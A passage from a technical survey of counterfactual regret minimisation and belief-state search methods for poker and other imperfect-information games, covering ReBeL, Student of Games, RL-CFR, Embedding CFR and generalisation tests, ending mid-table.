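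ReBeL also came close to equilibrium in Liar's Dice, where exact measurements are possible. In three versions of the game, its exploitability was between 0.015 and 0.024, compared with 0.001 to 0.002 for tabular CFR with the same number of iterations. ReBeL's figures are upper bounds because they average a limited number of randomised searches. A table is clearly better in games this small, and a value network becomes useful only when the table would be too large.

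### Student of Games

*Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) extended belief-state search to chess, Go, no-limit hold'em and Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a player whose location is usually hidden. The same algorithm learns all four games, training a separate network for each.

The main change is that the search tree grows during the search. It begins with the current situation and its immediate successors. The program then alternates between updating regrets on the tree and adding new situations to it. To find new situations, it simulates lines of play, choosing half the moves with CFR's average strategy and half with a rule that favours moves the networks rate highly. The search can therefore go deeper along the most relevant lines, whereas DeepStack and ReBeL fix the shape of the tree in advance.

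Like DeepStack, Student of Games uses stored opponent values, but it generates its training data through self-play. Unlike ReBeL, it can search much longer in play than it did in training without losing its theoretical guarantee. Longer training and longer searches both reduced exploitability in Leduc poker.

In chess, Student of Games was stronger than Stockfish 8 with four threads and one second per move. In Go, it won 2 of 400 games against AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for games without hidden information. CFR is less efficient than AlphaZero's search in such games because it recalculates the whole tree on every iteration. Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues estimate that Student of Games plays Go at the level of a top amateur or perhaps a professional. In Scotland Yard, it won 55% of its games against the best existing program, even when that program used 10 million simulations per search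 and Student of Games used 400.

It beat a 2019 version of Slumbot by 7 mbb/g, with a 95% margin of error of 3. This is much less than ReBeL's 45, but the two programs also differed in their search settings and choice of bets, so the comparison does not show which search algorithm is better.

### Faster searches and faster training

Belief-state search needs a lot of computing power. ReBeL used up to 128 machines with eight graphics processors each to generate its poker training data, and the search during play must finish within a few seconds.

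*Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Li and Huang, 2026) speeds up the search by dividing each CFR iteration into seven stages. The first two carry the reach probabilities down the tree. Several CPU threads then compute the opponent's reach probabilities and the showdown payoffs, while a GPU evaluates all the belief states at the edge of the search tree in one batch. The last two stages carry the values back up and update the regrets. The results are identical to those of an ordinary CFR search.

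On a desktop machine with five threads, this made the search 3.3 to 3.4 times as fast after the first betting round. An iteration on a tree with over a billion histories took about 50 milliseconds, so the program could run about 100 in five seconds. Since CFR's error bound shrinks with the square root of the number of iterations, 3.3 times as many iterations reduce that part of the bound by a factor of about 1.8, but they do not make the value network more accurate.

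In a separate test without a value network, on a small final-round tree, the solver reached about one-seventh of the exploitability of PokerRL, an established open-source program, in the same time. *GPU-CFR* (2026) instead compiles the game in advance into a fixed sequence of operations for a graphics processor. Its title gives an 80-fold speed-up, and its timings exclude compilation.

TurboReBeL, also from 2026, accelerates the training instead. The paper's title gives the speedup as a factor of 250, and Li and Huang used TurboReBeL's training method for the value network in their parallel solver. Such a gain matters most in training, because a program can use far more training examples with the same hardware.

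### How value errors enter the strategy

Moravčík and colleagues' proof for DeepStack shows how errors accumulate over a hand. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest total error, added over all of the opponent's possible hands, at any point where the program calls the network. The first search contributes at most $j\epsilon$ to exploitability, where $j$ depends on the number of such points. Each later search contributes up to $2j\epsilon$, because it relies on new network values at its edge and on stored opponent values that may already be wrong. After $d$ further searches of $T$ iterations each, exploitability is at most

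$$\frac{(d+1)\,k}{\sqrt T}+(2d+1)\,j\,\epsilon,$$

where $k$ is another constant that depends on the game. A longer search reduces only the first term. The second depends on the network and grows with the number of decisions. For example, with four further searches, $j=100$ and a total error of 1% of the pot, the second term alone is nine times the pot. The bound is therefore far too loose to predict how well a program will play, and DeepStack's restriction to a few bet sizes falls outside the proof.

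The measured errors of DeepStack's value networks were modest. The network for three public cards had an average loss of 0.008 of the pot on its training examples and 0.034 on new ones. The network for four public cards, which had ten times as many training examples, had a loss of 0.016 on those and 0.026 on new ones. The extra data probably helped the second network generalise, although the two networks also had different tasks. The new examples came from the same random generator as the training examples, so these figures do not measure how accurate the networks were on the belief states of real games. The figures may also be too high, because a situation can have several equilibria with different values for individual hands.

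A value network's average loss can hide serious errors, because the correct values sometimes jump. Suppose again that player one in Kuhn poker always bets the King and never the Queen. If player one bluffs with less than a third of the Jacks, player two should fold the Queen, and a bluff loses half a chip on average. If player one bluffs more often than that, player two should call with the Queen, and every bluff loses two chips. Checking the Jack always loses one chip, so the search settles at the bluffing rate where the value of a bluff crosses −1, which is exactly one third if the values are correct.

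A neural network tends to smooth out such a jump. If its estimate fell in a straight line from −1/2 at a bluffing rate of 30% to −2 at 60%, it would cross −1 at 40%. Player one would then bluff too often, and an opponent who always called with the Queen would gain about 0.022 chips per hand. The network's estimates would be almost exactly right except near the threshold, but equilibrium strategies often lie at such thresholds.

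### Removing the jumps with regularisation

Gravel, a belief-state search method from 2026, avoids these discontinuous functions through regularisation, which slightly changes the payoffs to favour some kinds of strategy. With an entropy bonus, for example, player two would gradually call more often with the Queen as player one bluffed more, and the value of a bluff would gradually fall.

Regularisation also makes it safe to start a new search from a belief state. Without an entropy bonus, every reply to the equilibrium mixture in the rock-paper-scissors variant is equally good, so a new search could return any of them. With a bonus of weight 0.1, the equilibrium becomes roughly 41% rock, 39% paper and 20% scissors, and the only best reply to this mixture is the mixture itself. A search from the correct beliefs must therefore return the equilibrium strategy, so Gravel does not need DeepStack's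 stored opponent values or ReBeL's random choice of iteration.

The disadvantage is that the program solves a slightly different game. In this example, the new mixture can lose up to 0.017 points per round in the original game, and a smaller bonus would reduce the loss. In no-limit hold'em, Gravel did significantly better against Slumbot than ReBeL and Student of Games did, using a tenth of the training samples and 1/32 of the search budget. The efficiency gain is impressive, but results against Slumbot are weak evidence about exploitability because Slumbot is a fixed opponent with known weaknesses.

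### Belief states the network rarely saw

ReBeL takes the probabilities of the opponent's hands from its own search, not from the opponent's actual habits, so an opponent's unusual style does not by itself lead to unfamiliar belief states. A player who bluffs far too often produces the same belief states as a perfect player who makes the same bets. Unfamiliar belief states come mainly from actions to which the search gave very low probability, such as an enormous bet in a small pot, and from early CFR iterations.

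The network still returns a value when the beliefs it receives are unlike those in its training data, and the search uses that value like any other. If the network overvalues the hands that follow an unlikely action, CFR will take that action more often. Further iterations cannot correct the mistake unless they change the beliefs enough to resemble those in the training data.

Each training method covers the rare cases differently. DeepStack generates a wide variety of situations, and ReBeL explores with random actions. Student of Games records the belief states that come up inside its searches and solves some of them later as training examples. Solving these produces further belief states, and it typically keeps 10% or 20% of them. Student of Games has the most direct method, because it trains the network on the belief states that the network has to evaluate during search.

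Changing the search after training can lead to belief states that self-play never produced. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues warn that this could happen when a ReBeL network is combined with older methods of safe search, which constrain the opponent's winnings. None of these training methods measures the resulting errors, which would require testing the network on belief states withheld from training.

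### When belief states become too large

A belief state includes a probability for every possible private holding. In hold'em each player can have 1,326 hands, so hand probabilities make up 2,652 of the 2,660 inputs to ReBeL's value network. Pot-limit Omaha, in which players receive four private cards, has 270,725 hands per player. In games with hidden moves, the number of possibilities can grow exponentially as play continues. ReBeL and Student of Games have to list every possibility, which makes them impractical for games such as reconnaissance chess, where players learn little about each other's pieces.

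In principle, the network could output a single number, the total value of a belief state, instead of a value for every hand. Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues proved that the values of individual hands can be calculated from how this total changes with the hand probabilities. The input would still contain a probability for every hand.

*Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček and Lisý, 2025) limits the number of possibilities with a learned abstraction. Its method, LAMIR, trains a model of the game from complete records of play, so the search does not need the rules. One part of the model converts a player's information into an internal representation, another predicts how both players' representations change after their moves, and a third predicts which actions are legal. During training, LAMIR groups similar information sets, with a fixed limit on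 the number of groups per player in each public situation. CFR then searches this smaller game.

Kubíček and Lisý compared LAMIR with Regularised Nash Dynamics, a policy gradient method that does not search during play and that reached human level in the board game Stratego. In small games, LAMIR's search produced less exploitable strategies. In large games, where some decisions involved over 10^18 possible hidden states, LAMIR won up to 80% of its games against Regularised Nash Dynamics. The current version handles only games without chance events, which excludes poker. Its groups can also hide important distinctions, as in any abstraction, and measuring exploitability takes too much computation in the large games where this matters most.

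Other methods approximate the beliefs or avoid common knowledge. *A Fine tuning Approach to Belief State Modeling* uses a generative model of the hidden information and adjusts its parameters at each step of play, which makes approximate belief-state search possible when a table of probabilities would be too large. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes a search that does not need the full public belief state and that achieved superhuman play in dark chess, also called Fog of War chess. Kubíček and Lisý point out that such methods still leave too many possibilities in the largest games they studied.

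## Letting a network choose the actions and card groupings the solver uses

In DeepStack and ReBeL, human experts decide which bets the search considers. A no-limit player with 20,000 chips and a minimum bet of 100 has almost 20,000 possible bets, of which the programs consider only a few. A longer list takes more computation, because going from six actions to nine at four successive decisions can multiply the lines of play by five. But a player whose list is too short loses money. In a DeepStack experiment that *RL-CFR* cites, a player with bets of half the pot, the pot and twice the pot won 96 mbb/g against a player with only the pot-sized bet.

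Any fixed list of actions also fits some situations badly. A new public card may favour one player so much that many tiny bets become profitable, while in other situations no bet is worth making. Fixed groupings of hands have the same weakness. A network can instead choose the actions and groupings to suit the situation, and CFR can then solve the resulting smaller game.

### How RL-CFR picks bet sizes

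RL-CFR adds a small network to ReBeL. Before each search, the network proposes up to three bet sizes in addition to folding, calling and going all-in, which are always included. CFR then solves the resulting tree as usual. Li, Fang and Huang train the network by reinforcement learning.

The state is 64 numbers describing the public cards, chips, positions and previous actions. It leaves out the hand probabilities of the public belief state, partly because there are so many. Also, if the bet sizes depended on these probabilities, the tree would keep changing while CFR was solving it, and CFR could converge poorly.

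The action is a vector of six numbers between −1 and 1, two for each possible bet. The first number of each pair, $x$, sets the size, and the second, $y$, switches the bet on or off:

$$\text{bet}=\begin{cases}2.5\,(x+1)\times\text{pot} & \text{if } y\ge 0,\\ \text{none} & \text{if } y<0.\end{cases}$$

The sizes therefore range from zero to five times the pot, and the program moves each one to the nearest legal bet.

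The reward is the gain over a default list with bets of half the pot, the pot and twice the pot:

$$r=v(\beta,\text{proposed list})-v(\beta,\text{default list}).$$

Here $\beta$ is the current belief state and $v$ is the acting player's expected payoff after CFR solves the tree. Each training example requires two searches, which differ only in the bets available at the first decision.

A second network, the critic, learns to predict the reward from the state and the vector. Training then adjusts the first network to produce vectors for which the critic predicts a high reward. During play the program needs only one search per decision, and it uses the default list if the critic predicts a negative reward.

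### An illustrative choice of bets

This example does not come from the paper. The pot holds 600 chips. Player one has a King or a Jack with equal probability. Player two has an Ace one time in three and a Queen otherwise. Player one can check, which leads to a showdown, or bet, after which player two can only call or fold.

If player one always checks, the King beats the Queen in a third of all deals, so player one collects 200 chips on average. If player one bets, the best plan is to bet every King and just enough Jacks to make calling with a Queen break even:

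| Player one's bet | Share of Jacks to bluff | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| 150 (a quarter of the pot) | 1/5 | 210 |
| 300 (half the pot) | 1/3 | 200 |
| 600 (the pot) | 1/2 | 150 |
| 1,200 (twice the pot) | 2/3 | 0 |

Large bets lose too much to the Ace, so with the default list player one can do no better than check. A network that outputs $x=-0.9$ for one bet and switches off the other two gives player one a quarter-pot bet, which earns 10 chips more than checking. With a big blind of 100 chips, the reward is 100 mbb/g. The new tree is also smaller than the default one.

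The gain depends on player two being unable to raise. Suppose player two may raise to 1,050 chips and does so with every Ace and a quarter of the Queens. Player one's betting plan then earns 135 chips, 65 fewer than checking. A search that omits the raise would still give the quarter-pot bet a positive reward. In Waugh and colleagues' abstraction experiments, an added option also looked good only because the opponent's best reply was missing.

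RL-CFR's search lets the opponent raise, so it would avoid this mistake. But the opponent's raises also come from a short list, and after the first two decisions the tree contains only one bet size besides all-in. The reward may therefore be too high for bets whose best replies are not on the list.

The trained network often makes choices that a fixed list would not allow. In one hand that Li, Fang and Huang describe, the only bet it offered on the flop was all-in, and the program checked with every hand it could hold. After the next card, the network offered a bet of one big blind into a pot of eight. The program made this bet 79% of the time, and the estimated gain over the default list was 42 mbb/g.

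### How much the learned bets won

Li, Fang and Huang tested RL-CFR in two-player no-limit hold'em with stacks of 200 big blinds. Its main opponent was their own copy of ReBeL, which used the default list of actions. They also tested two ways of using more computation with fixed lists. One solved the game with three different lists and kept the best, and the other used a single list of nine actions at the first decision.

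| Opponent | Hands | RL-CFR's win rate (mbb/g) | Opponent's search time relative to RL-CFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of ReBeL | over 600,000 | 64 ± 11 | 1 |
| Slumbot | over 250,000 | 84 ± 17 | not given |
| Best of three fixed lists | 100,000 | 21 ± 26 | 3 |
| Nine-action list | 100,000 | 23 ± 28 | 1.5 |

The win against the copy of ReBeL is the clearest result. Both programs used value networks trained with the default list, so the difference comes from the choice of bets. Each program also had access to the other's strategy, so ReBeL could assign the correct probabilities to its opponent's possible hands after an unusual bet. But ReBeL's search did not account for such bets when choosing its own actions. Part of the 64 mbb/g margin may therefore come from this weakness, which a different opponent might not have.

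The margins in the last two rows include zero, so a longer fixed list may be just as strong as RL-CFR. RL-CFR's demonstrated advantage over these lists is shorter search time.

The result against Slumbot is harder to interpret. The copy of ReBeL beat Slumbot by only 18 ± 16 mbb/g, so the learned bets appear to add 66 mbb/g. But Slumbot has to approximate any bet that its precomputed strategy does not cover. In *Efficient Online Pruning and Abstraction for Imperfect Information Extensive-Form Games*, Li and Huang (2025) tested a different solver against Slumbot with two sets of bets. It won 96 ± 43 with its usual sizes and 187 ± 66 with bets of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 times the pot, which they chose because Slumbot may play worse against unusual sizes. The error margins are wide, but bets can evidently gain against Slumbot by being unusual sizes, and RL-CFR often uses such sizes.

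Exploitability would be better evidence, but Li, Fang and Huang measured it only in the final betting round, not in the first three, where the search relies on the value network. Over 10,000 random situations, exploitability was 17 mbb/g for RL-CFR and 20 for the copy of ReBeL, but they do not say which bets the worst-case opponent could make.

Training took a moderate amount of computation, on a server with eight graphics processors and 80 processor cores. The value network has 18 million parameters, while the network that picks bets and its critic have about 20,000 each. Training these two small networks took about 30% as much computation as training the value network. The copy of ReBeL was trained on fewer samples than the original and did worse against Slumbot, so it is unclear how much learned bets would improve a fully trained ReBeL.

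### Replacing clusters of hands with weights

Grouping hands involves a similar choice. The solver shares regrets only between hands in the same cluster, and it plays those hands identically. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding*, give an example of two similar hands from hold'em. In the first, a player holds the ace and nine of spades, and the public cards are the nine of hearts and the jack and queen of spades. In the second, the player holds the ace and ten of spades, and the ten of hearts replaces the nine. Both hands have a pair and need one more spade for a flush, but only the second makes a straight flush with the king of spades. If the two hands are in one cluster, the solver can't play them differently, and if they are in separate clusters, it can't apply what it learns about one to the other.

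Their method, Embedding CFR, stores a limited number of shared strategies, which they call advisors. Each hand has a vector of weights over these strategies, and the weights add up to one. If $\phi_{p,q}$ is the weight that hand $q$ gives to shared strategy $p$, the hand's own strategy is the weighted mixture

$$\sigma(I_q,a)=\sum_p \phi_{p,q}\,\sigma(e_p,a).$$

After each iteration, the hand's regrets flow back to the shared strategies with the same weights:

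$$R(e_p,a)=\sum_q \phi_{p,q}\,R(I_q,a).$$

Regret matching then updates each shared strategy. The program stores regrets only for the shared strategies, not for individual hands. Ordinary clustering is the special case in which every hand puts all its weight on one strategy.

Suppose there are two shared strategies. Hand A's weights on them are 80% and 20%, and hand B's are 60% and 40%. Both hands start by betting half the time. On the first iteration, A's regrets are +1 for betting and −1 for checking, and B's are the reverse.

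If the two hands share a single cluster, their regrets cancel and both keep betting half the time. If they are in separate clusters, A always bets and B never does. Under Embedding CFR, the first shared strategy receives a regret of 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2 for betting, and the second receives 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2. The first then always bets and the second always checks, so A bets 80% of the time and B 60%. This separates the two hands, but B now bets more often than the original 50%, even though its own regrets favour checking.

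With these weights, the betting frequencies of A and B cannot differ by more than 20 percentage points, however long CFR runs. Embedding CFR therefore works well when similar hands call for similar play. If the correct play changes abruptly between two hands with similar weights, more iterations cannot fix the error.

### Where the weights come from

A table of weights for every hand would be too large for hold'em, so a network computes them from the cards when CFR needs them. Before solving begins, Fu and colleagues train the network to predict a hand's chances of winning, drawing and losing against a random opposing hand, in the current round and each earlier one. The network must predict these chances from the weights alone, so hands with similar chances tend to receive similar weights.

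The weights depend only on the cards, so the same network works after any sequence of bets. The regrets depend on the betting, and the program stores a separate set of shared strategies for each betting sequence.

This training target measures card strength, which does not always indicate how a hand should be played. *Effective, Efficient, and General Information Abstraction for Imperfect-Information Extensive-Form Games* (Li and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a player who holds the ace of hearts when three hearts are on the board. The hand may be weak, but it is good for bluffing because the opponent cannot have the best flush. Training a network on winning chances does not teach it to separate this hand from other weak hands.

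### The comparison at equal memory

Fu and colleagues tested Embedding CFR on Numeral211 hold'em, a small game with 40 cards, one private card per player, two public cards and fixed bet sizes. When hands that differ only in suit are counted as one, the second betting round has 2,250 kinds of hand and the third has 3,957. Each method could use only 225 groups or shared strategies in the second round and 396 in the third, about a tenth of the total. No method grouped hands in the first round.

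Fu and colleagues compared Embedding CFR with three clustering methods, including the one used in Libratus, a program that beat top professionals. After 1,024 iterations of about a million sampled hands each, the three clustering methods had similar exploitability, and Embedding CFR's was clearly lower. The results are shown as curves, without the final values.

Equal memory here means an equal number of groups or shared strategies. It doesn't count the network's parameters or the record of which hand belongs to which cluster. Running time is also a concern, because each update spreads a hand's regrets over hundreds of shared strategies instead of one cluster. The extended version of the paper reports that each experiment took about 34 days on 32 processor threads, but it does not give separate times for the methods.

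### Grouping hands again in every search

Li and Huang's 2025 solver, EVPA, groups hands by expected payoff instead of card strength. Ten networks estimate what each hand would earn at the current decision and at later points in the search tree. Hands with similar estimates throughout the tree go into the same group. This takes less than a second, so EVPA can form new groups for every search.

Grouping cards speeds up the early progress of a search but limits how good its final strategy can be. Against a copy of DeepStack, with each search limited to ten million visits to information sets, EVPA won 930 ± 23 mbb/g with 169 groups and 844 ± 26 without grouping. With 100 million visits, it won 125 ± 27 with groups and 202 ± 31 without.

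EVPA also uses these networks to remove actions before CFR starts. It deletes an action for a particular hand if even the highest of the ten estimates is clearly worse than the lowest estimate for an alternative. Li and Huang bound the chance of deleting a good action at $(|A|-1)/\binom{30}{10}$, or about one in ten million with four actions. This assumes that the ten networks make independent errors. But the value of a hand depends on the players' hand probabilities, which none of the networks receives as input, so all ten could be wrong in the same way. If a good action is deleted as a result, CFR cannot recover it, because it is no longer in the tree.

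Grouping hands well may not require a network. Li and Huang's 2026 method, WEVA, runs a few CFR iterations on the full subgame and groups hands by their expected payoffs in that run. The ranking of hands stabilises long before the strategy does. In all three test games, the ranking after ten iterations had a correlation above 0.996 with the ranking after 50,000.

In final-round hold'em with 50 groups, ten such iterations reduced exploitability to 0.0028 of the pot, from 0.0033 with groups based on winning chances. With 200 groups, ten iterations gave no improvement, but 500 iterations reduced exploitability from 0.0019 to 0.0014. By Li and Huang's formula for the amount of computation, those 500 iterations take more than solving the grouped game afterwards. WEVA also requires the whole ungrouped subgame to fit in memory. Li and Huang compared it only with hand-designed groupings, so it is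 still unknown whether learned groups are better.

### What remains of CFR's guarantee

Of the methods covered here, RL-CFR changes tabular CFR the least. Its network chooses which bets to include in the game tree before the search begins. It never changes a regret, so CFR still approaches an equilibrium of that tree, apart from errors in the value network. The network can leave out a good bet or include a useless one, but the player can always fold, call or go all-in. An equilibrium of the tree is not guaranteed to be an equilibrium of the full game, where the opponent may use bets that the tree omits.

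Embedding CFR changes the regret updates, which weakens its theoretical support. Fu and colleagues prove that a shared strategy's regret tends to fall in the special case where every hand follows that one strategy. They acknowledge that they cannot prove convergence when hands mix several strategies, as they normally do. Embedding CFR also gives every iteration equal weight when averaging the shared strategies, whereas CFR's proof requires weighting by the player's own probability of reaching the decision. The main evidence that the method works is therefore its low exploitability in Numeral211 hold'em.

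Grouping can also break the assumption of perfect recall. If two hands belong to different groups in one round and the same group in the next, the player in the smaller game forgets which of the two it held. Kubíček and Lisý point out that CFR then has no general guarantee of convergence, though it still converges in some classes of such games. Their learned groupings meet a condition that guarantees convergence in Goofspiel, but not in Stratego or dark chess.

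### Other stack sizes and other games

RL-CFR expresses bets as fractions of the pot and includes the chips in its state, so it could in principle adapt to different stacks. Its value network was trained on stacks from 50 to 250 big blinds, but all the reported matches used 200, so they do not show whether the learned bets also help with short stacks, where an all-in bet is often a natural size. EVPA was also trained on a wider range of stacks than it was tested on. In their later work on parallel search, Li and Huang used fixed bet lists to keep the comparisons fair, so those experiments do not test learned ones.

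The weights in Embedding CFR should carry over more easily to new stacks or bet sizes, because they depend only on the cards. CFR would have to solve the new game, but the network would not need retraining. A different deck or ranking of hands would require a new network. Fu and colleagues tested neither kind of change. They trained the network on all 1,096,680 card combinations of the final round, so it was never used on a hand outside its training data.

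The evidence on transfer between games concerns training methods, not trained networks. Kubíček and Lisý used the same settings for three sizes of Goofspiel but trained a new model for each, and the best way to group information sets still varied. In the largest version, the solver won 80% of games against a policy gradient method when it grouped information sets by legal actions, and 62% when it grouped them by a learned strategy. In the smallest version, it won 54% with the legal-action groups and 62% with the strategy-based groups.

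## Testing whether the learned parts generalise

A solver that replaces the regret table with a network may reach low exploitability through compression, generalisation or both. Compression means storing the values of situations in the training data using fewer numbers than a table would need. Generalisation means predicting good values for situations absent from the training data. Most experiments on hybrids sample every part of the game, so their results demonstrate compression but only suggest generalisation.

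Deep CFR's results in flop hold'em are stronger evidence of generalisation, because its memory held no samples from most of the information sets. But the missing information sets were scattered across the whole game, so the network never had to play a kind of situation for which it had no data. Many of the missing hands also had near-copies in the memory, such as the same hand in other suits.

A low training error doesn't show that a network generalises either. *Model-free Neural Counterfactual Regret Minimization with Bootstrap Learning* (2020) reports that regret networks can overfit, fitting the noise in their samples and becoming less accurate elsewhere. To test generalisation directly, researchers have to withhold some situations from training and then measure exploitability on the full game. The worst-case opponent used in that measurement takes advantage of any bad play in the withheld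 situations, as far as the cards allow.

### Withholding cards in Leduc poker

In *Local Updates, Global Learning (LUGL)*, Milec, Samothrakis and colleagues tested generalisation by training solvers on Leduc poker without certain combinations of cards and measuring exploitability over 1,000 iterations. One solver was ordinary Deep CFR. The other two trained a separate small model for each betting sequence, one using decision trees and the other using splines (smooth curves joined from polynomial pieces).

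The generalisation test had four cases. One withheld a Jack and a King, one a Jack and a Queen, and one two Queens. The remaining case is unclear because the text describes it as a Queen and a Jack, but the plot is labelled Queen and King. The discrepancy affects how much data was missing. If "Jack and Queen" and "Queen and Jack" are different cases, the order must matter, with one card private and the other public. If the plot label is right, each case may cover both orders.

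The number of missing information sets follows from the rules. The usual count of 468 per player treats the two cards of each rank as different. In the first round, a player can hold any one of six cards and act after any of three betting sequences, which gives 18 information sets. In the second round, there are 30 combinations of private and public cards and 15 betting sequences, which gives 450.

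| Withheld cards | Card combinations | Information sets per player | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Queens | 2 | 30 | 6.4% |
| Two different ranks, one order | 4 | 60 | 12.8% |
| Two different ranks, both orders | 8 | 120 | 25.6% |

All three solvers did worse in every case than with complete training data. The separate models did clearly better than Deep CFR. With two Queens withheld, Deep CFR failed to learn a coherent strategy, and the separate models' results varied widely from run to run.

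Milec and colleagues plot these results on a logarithmic scale and don't list the final values. Judging by the scales, the best solvers got down to an exploitability of around 0.1 in the three cases with different ranks, but no solver got that low with two Queens withheld, even though that case removed the fewest information sets.

### Why two Queens are hard to predict

Milec and colleagues suggest that these situations are difficult because they are strategically important. Another, more specific explanation is the way the solvers represent cards. The input has a separate on-off entry for each possible private card and each possible public card, and nothing in it shows when two cards match.

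The table below gives the chance of beating a random opposing card in the second round, counting a tie as half a win:

| Private card | Public Jack | Public Queen | Public King |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | 100% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Queen | 12.5% | 100% (withheld) | 62.5% |
| King | 62.5% | 62.5% | 100% |

A pair of Queens always wins. But every training example with a Queen in either position has a winning chance of 12.5% or 62.5%, so a model that relies on similar examples will rate the pair as mediocre. To get it right, the model has to learn that matching cards win from only two examples, the pair of Jacks and the pair of Kings, and then apply this rule to Queens.

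A different input encoding could make the test almost trivial. Regression CFR's hand-made features include the chance of winning against a random hand, which is 100% for all three pairs. With that feature, a pair of Queens would look much like a pair of Jacks or Kings. The test therefore measures the model and its input encoding together, and a failure may be due more to the encoding than to the model.

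The separate models had an easier task in one respect, because each only had to learn how regrets depend on the cards after a fixed betting sequence, and every sequence still appeared in the training data. The same design would fail on a withheld betting sequence, because the model for that sequence would have no data. It would also be impractical in no-limit games, which have far too many sequences to train a model for each.

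Decision trees could plausibly vary this widely between runs, because small differences in the samples can change which card a tree splits on first. A tree that first splits on the private card may group the missing pair with other Queens, while one that first splits on the public card may group it with a King.

According to the paper, the algorithms never encountered these combinations during training, which suggests that they were never dealt. If so, the solvers trained on a different game. With a Queen on the table, no opponent would ever hold the other Queen, so a King could not lose. Even a perfect solution of that game would overplay Kings in real Leduc, which would raise the measured exploitability without any failure to generalise.

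A simple bound could help separate the two effects. A player is dealt a pair of Queens in one deal out of 15, and the payoff range is 26 chips. If a player made mistakes only with this pair and otherwise played an equilibrium strategy, those mistakes could cost at most 26/15, or about 1.7, chips per hand. Any exploitability above that would have to come from mistakes in other situations.

This experiment is good evidence that Deep CFR does not reliably handle unseen hands, but it is weaker evidence about large games. Withholding one pair in Leduc leaves only two others to learn from, whereas in Hold'em, which has thirteen ranks, it would leave twelve. Leduc could therefore make generalisation look harder than it is in real poker. Repeating the test with more ranks would show whether the problem shrinks as the number of examples grows.

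### Boosted trees in place of networks

The main experiment in the same paper replaced Deep CFR's networks with gradient-boosted trees. Boosting builds one model out of many small decision trees. Each new tree learns to predict the earlier trees' remaining errors, and the model adds a fraction of the new tree's output to its running prediction. Deep CFR trains a new model from scratch on every iteration, so boosted trees can replace the networks without other changes.

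The solver with boosted trees reached lower exploitability than ordinary Deep CFR in Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, Liar's Dice and a four-card version of Goofspiel. In Leduc, the separate models for each betting sequence did even better, although they were simpler.

Both kinds of model received the same number of samples but not the same amount of training. Outside Kuhn poker, the network trained for 750 steps on batches of 2,048, so it processed about 1.5 million samples per iteration, each once. The boosted model used a data set of the same size but trained on it for 200 rounds of trees, each using 80% of the data. Other researchers have trained new networks for 3,000 steps per iteration in Leduc, so training the network for longer might have closed part of the gap.

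Milec and colleagues also tested boosted trees in Flop5 Hold'em, a variant of flop hold'em in which all five public cards appear at once. The game has about eight billion information sets per player. The trees played against Single Deep CFR, which was trained in five independent runs. Five boosted runs used roughly four million samples per iteration, about as many as the network, and took about 15 times as long to train. Another five used one million samples and took about 1.5 times as long as the network.

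Every five iterations, each boosted run played each network run for two million hands. The boosted trees won by about 100 mbb/g overall. Their advantage was noisy at first, probably because some network runs started badly, but settled after about 20 iterations. The matches didn't test whether the boosted trees were also harder to exploit.

The network may again have had too little training. Its 2,000 steps covered about 3% of a full memory, whereas Brown and colleagues' original set-up made a complete pass on every iteration. Milec and colleagues also tried networks with about 30,000 and 418,000 parameters, and both did worse than the standard one with 111,000. But a larger network usually needs more training, so the poor result of the largest one does not rule out undertraining.

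These experiments still make it hard to attribute Deep CFR's success to neural networks in particular. A solver improves on a table when its model shares information between similar situations, and several kinds of regression can do that. Regression CFR already used a single regression tree in 2014. Neural networks remain the more natural choice for methods that continue training from the previous weights, and for models that output a value for each of more than a thousand hands.

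However, better results with complete training data are not evidence of better generalisation. The withheld-card test included the separate splines and decision trees but not the boosted model. The paper credits its approach in general with better generalisation, but this is untested for boosted trees.

### Learning how to solve a family of games

A regret network learns about one game. In *Meta-Learning in Self-Play Regret Minimization*, Sychrovský, Schmid and colleagues (2025) instead trained a network on many similar games to improve how CFR updates its strategies. This is called meta-learning because the network learns a learning rule. CFR still starts from zero regrets in a new game, but the network is trained to help it converge in fewer iterations.

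Their main method, neural predictive CFR (NPCFR), adds a learned correction $\pi_\theta$ to predictive CFR's usual guess that the next regret will equal the last one:

$$p^{t+1}(I,a)=r^t(I,a)+\pi_\theta(I,a),\qquad \sigma^{t+1}(I,a)\propto\max\big(R^t(I,a)+p^{t+1}(I,a),\,0\big).$$

The correction depends on the latest and accumulated regrets, a description of the information set and what happened in earlier iterations. It can also depend on the regrets at other information sets, whereas ordinary CFR updates each one separately. A more radical version, the neural online algorithm (NOA), drops regret matching and has the network output the strategy directly.

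Training draws a game $g$ from the family, runs the algorithm for $T=32$ iterations and adjusts the network to reduce

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb E_{g}\Big[\sum_{i}\sum_{I\in\mathcal I_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_a r^t(I,a)\Big].$$

This measure adds up the largest regret at each information set on each iteration for both players. The sum is an upper limit on the accumulated regret, because no single action can gain more over 32 iterations than choosing the best action on each iteration would. A low value therefore guarantees that the average strategies are hard to exploit.

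Minimising accumulated regret directly can push the strategy in the wrong direction. Sychrovský and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, in which player two wins a chip by guessing whether player one chose heads or tails, and loses a chip otherwise. If player one always chooses heads on the first iteration and a third of the time on the second, they have still chosen heads too often overall. Minimising accumulated regret therefore pushes the second iteration even further towards tails to compensate. The sum used in training measures the second iteration separately, so minimising it moves that iteration towards an equal mixture, which is the equilibrium.

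An earlier version of the method treated the opponent's behaviour as fixed when it adjusted the network. In self-play, this amounts to a policy gradient method, which can cycle between strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. The new version accounts for how changing one player's strategy also changes the other player's regrets, and therefore their later strategies.

### Tests on river poker

The main test used the last betting round of no-limit hold'em, after all the public cards are known. Each game had five random public cards and random probabilities for the players' hands, generated by DeepStack's method. Everything else was the same in every game. The stacks were nine times the ante, and players could fold, check, call, bet the pot or go all-in. Each game had 24,696 information sets. Training took ten hours on one processor.

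The table shows the average number of iterations each method needed to reach a given exploitability, measured in antes:

| Method | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFR | 4 | 11 | 70 | 162 |
| CFR+ | 5 | 10 | 33 | 54 |
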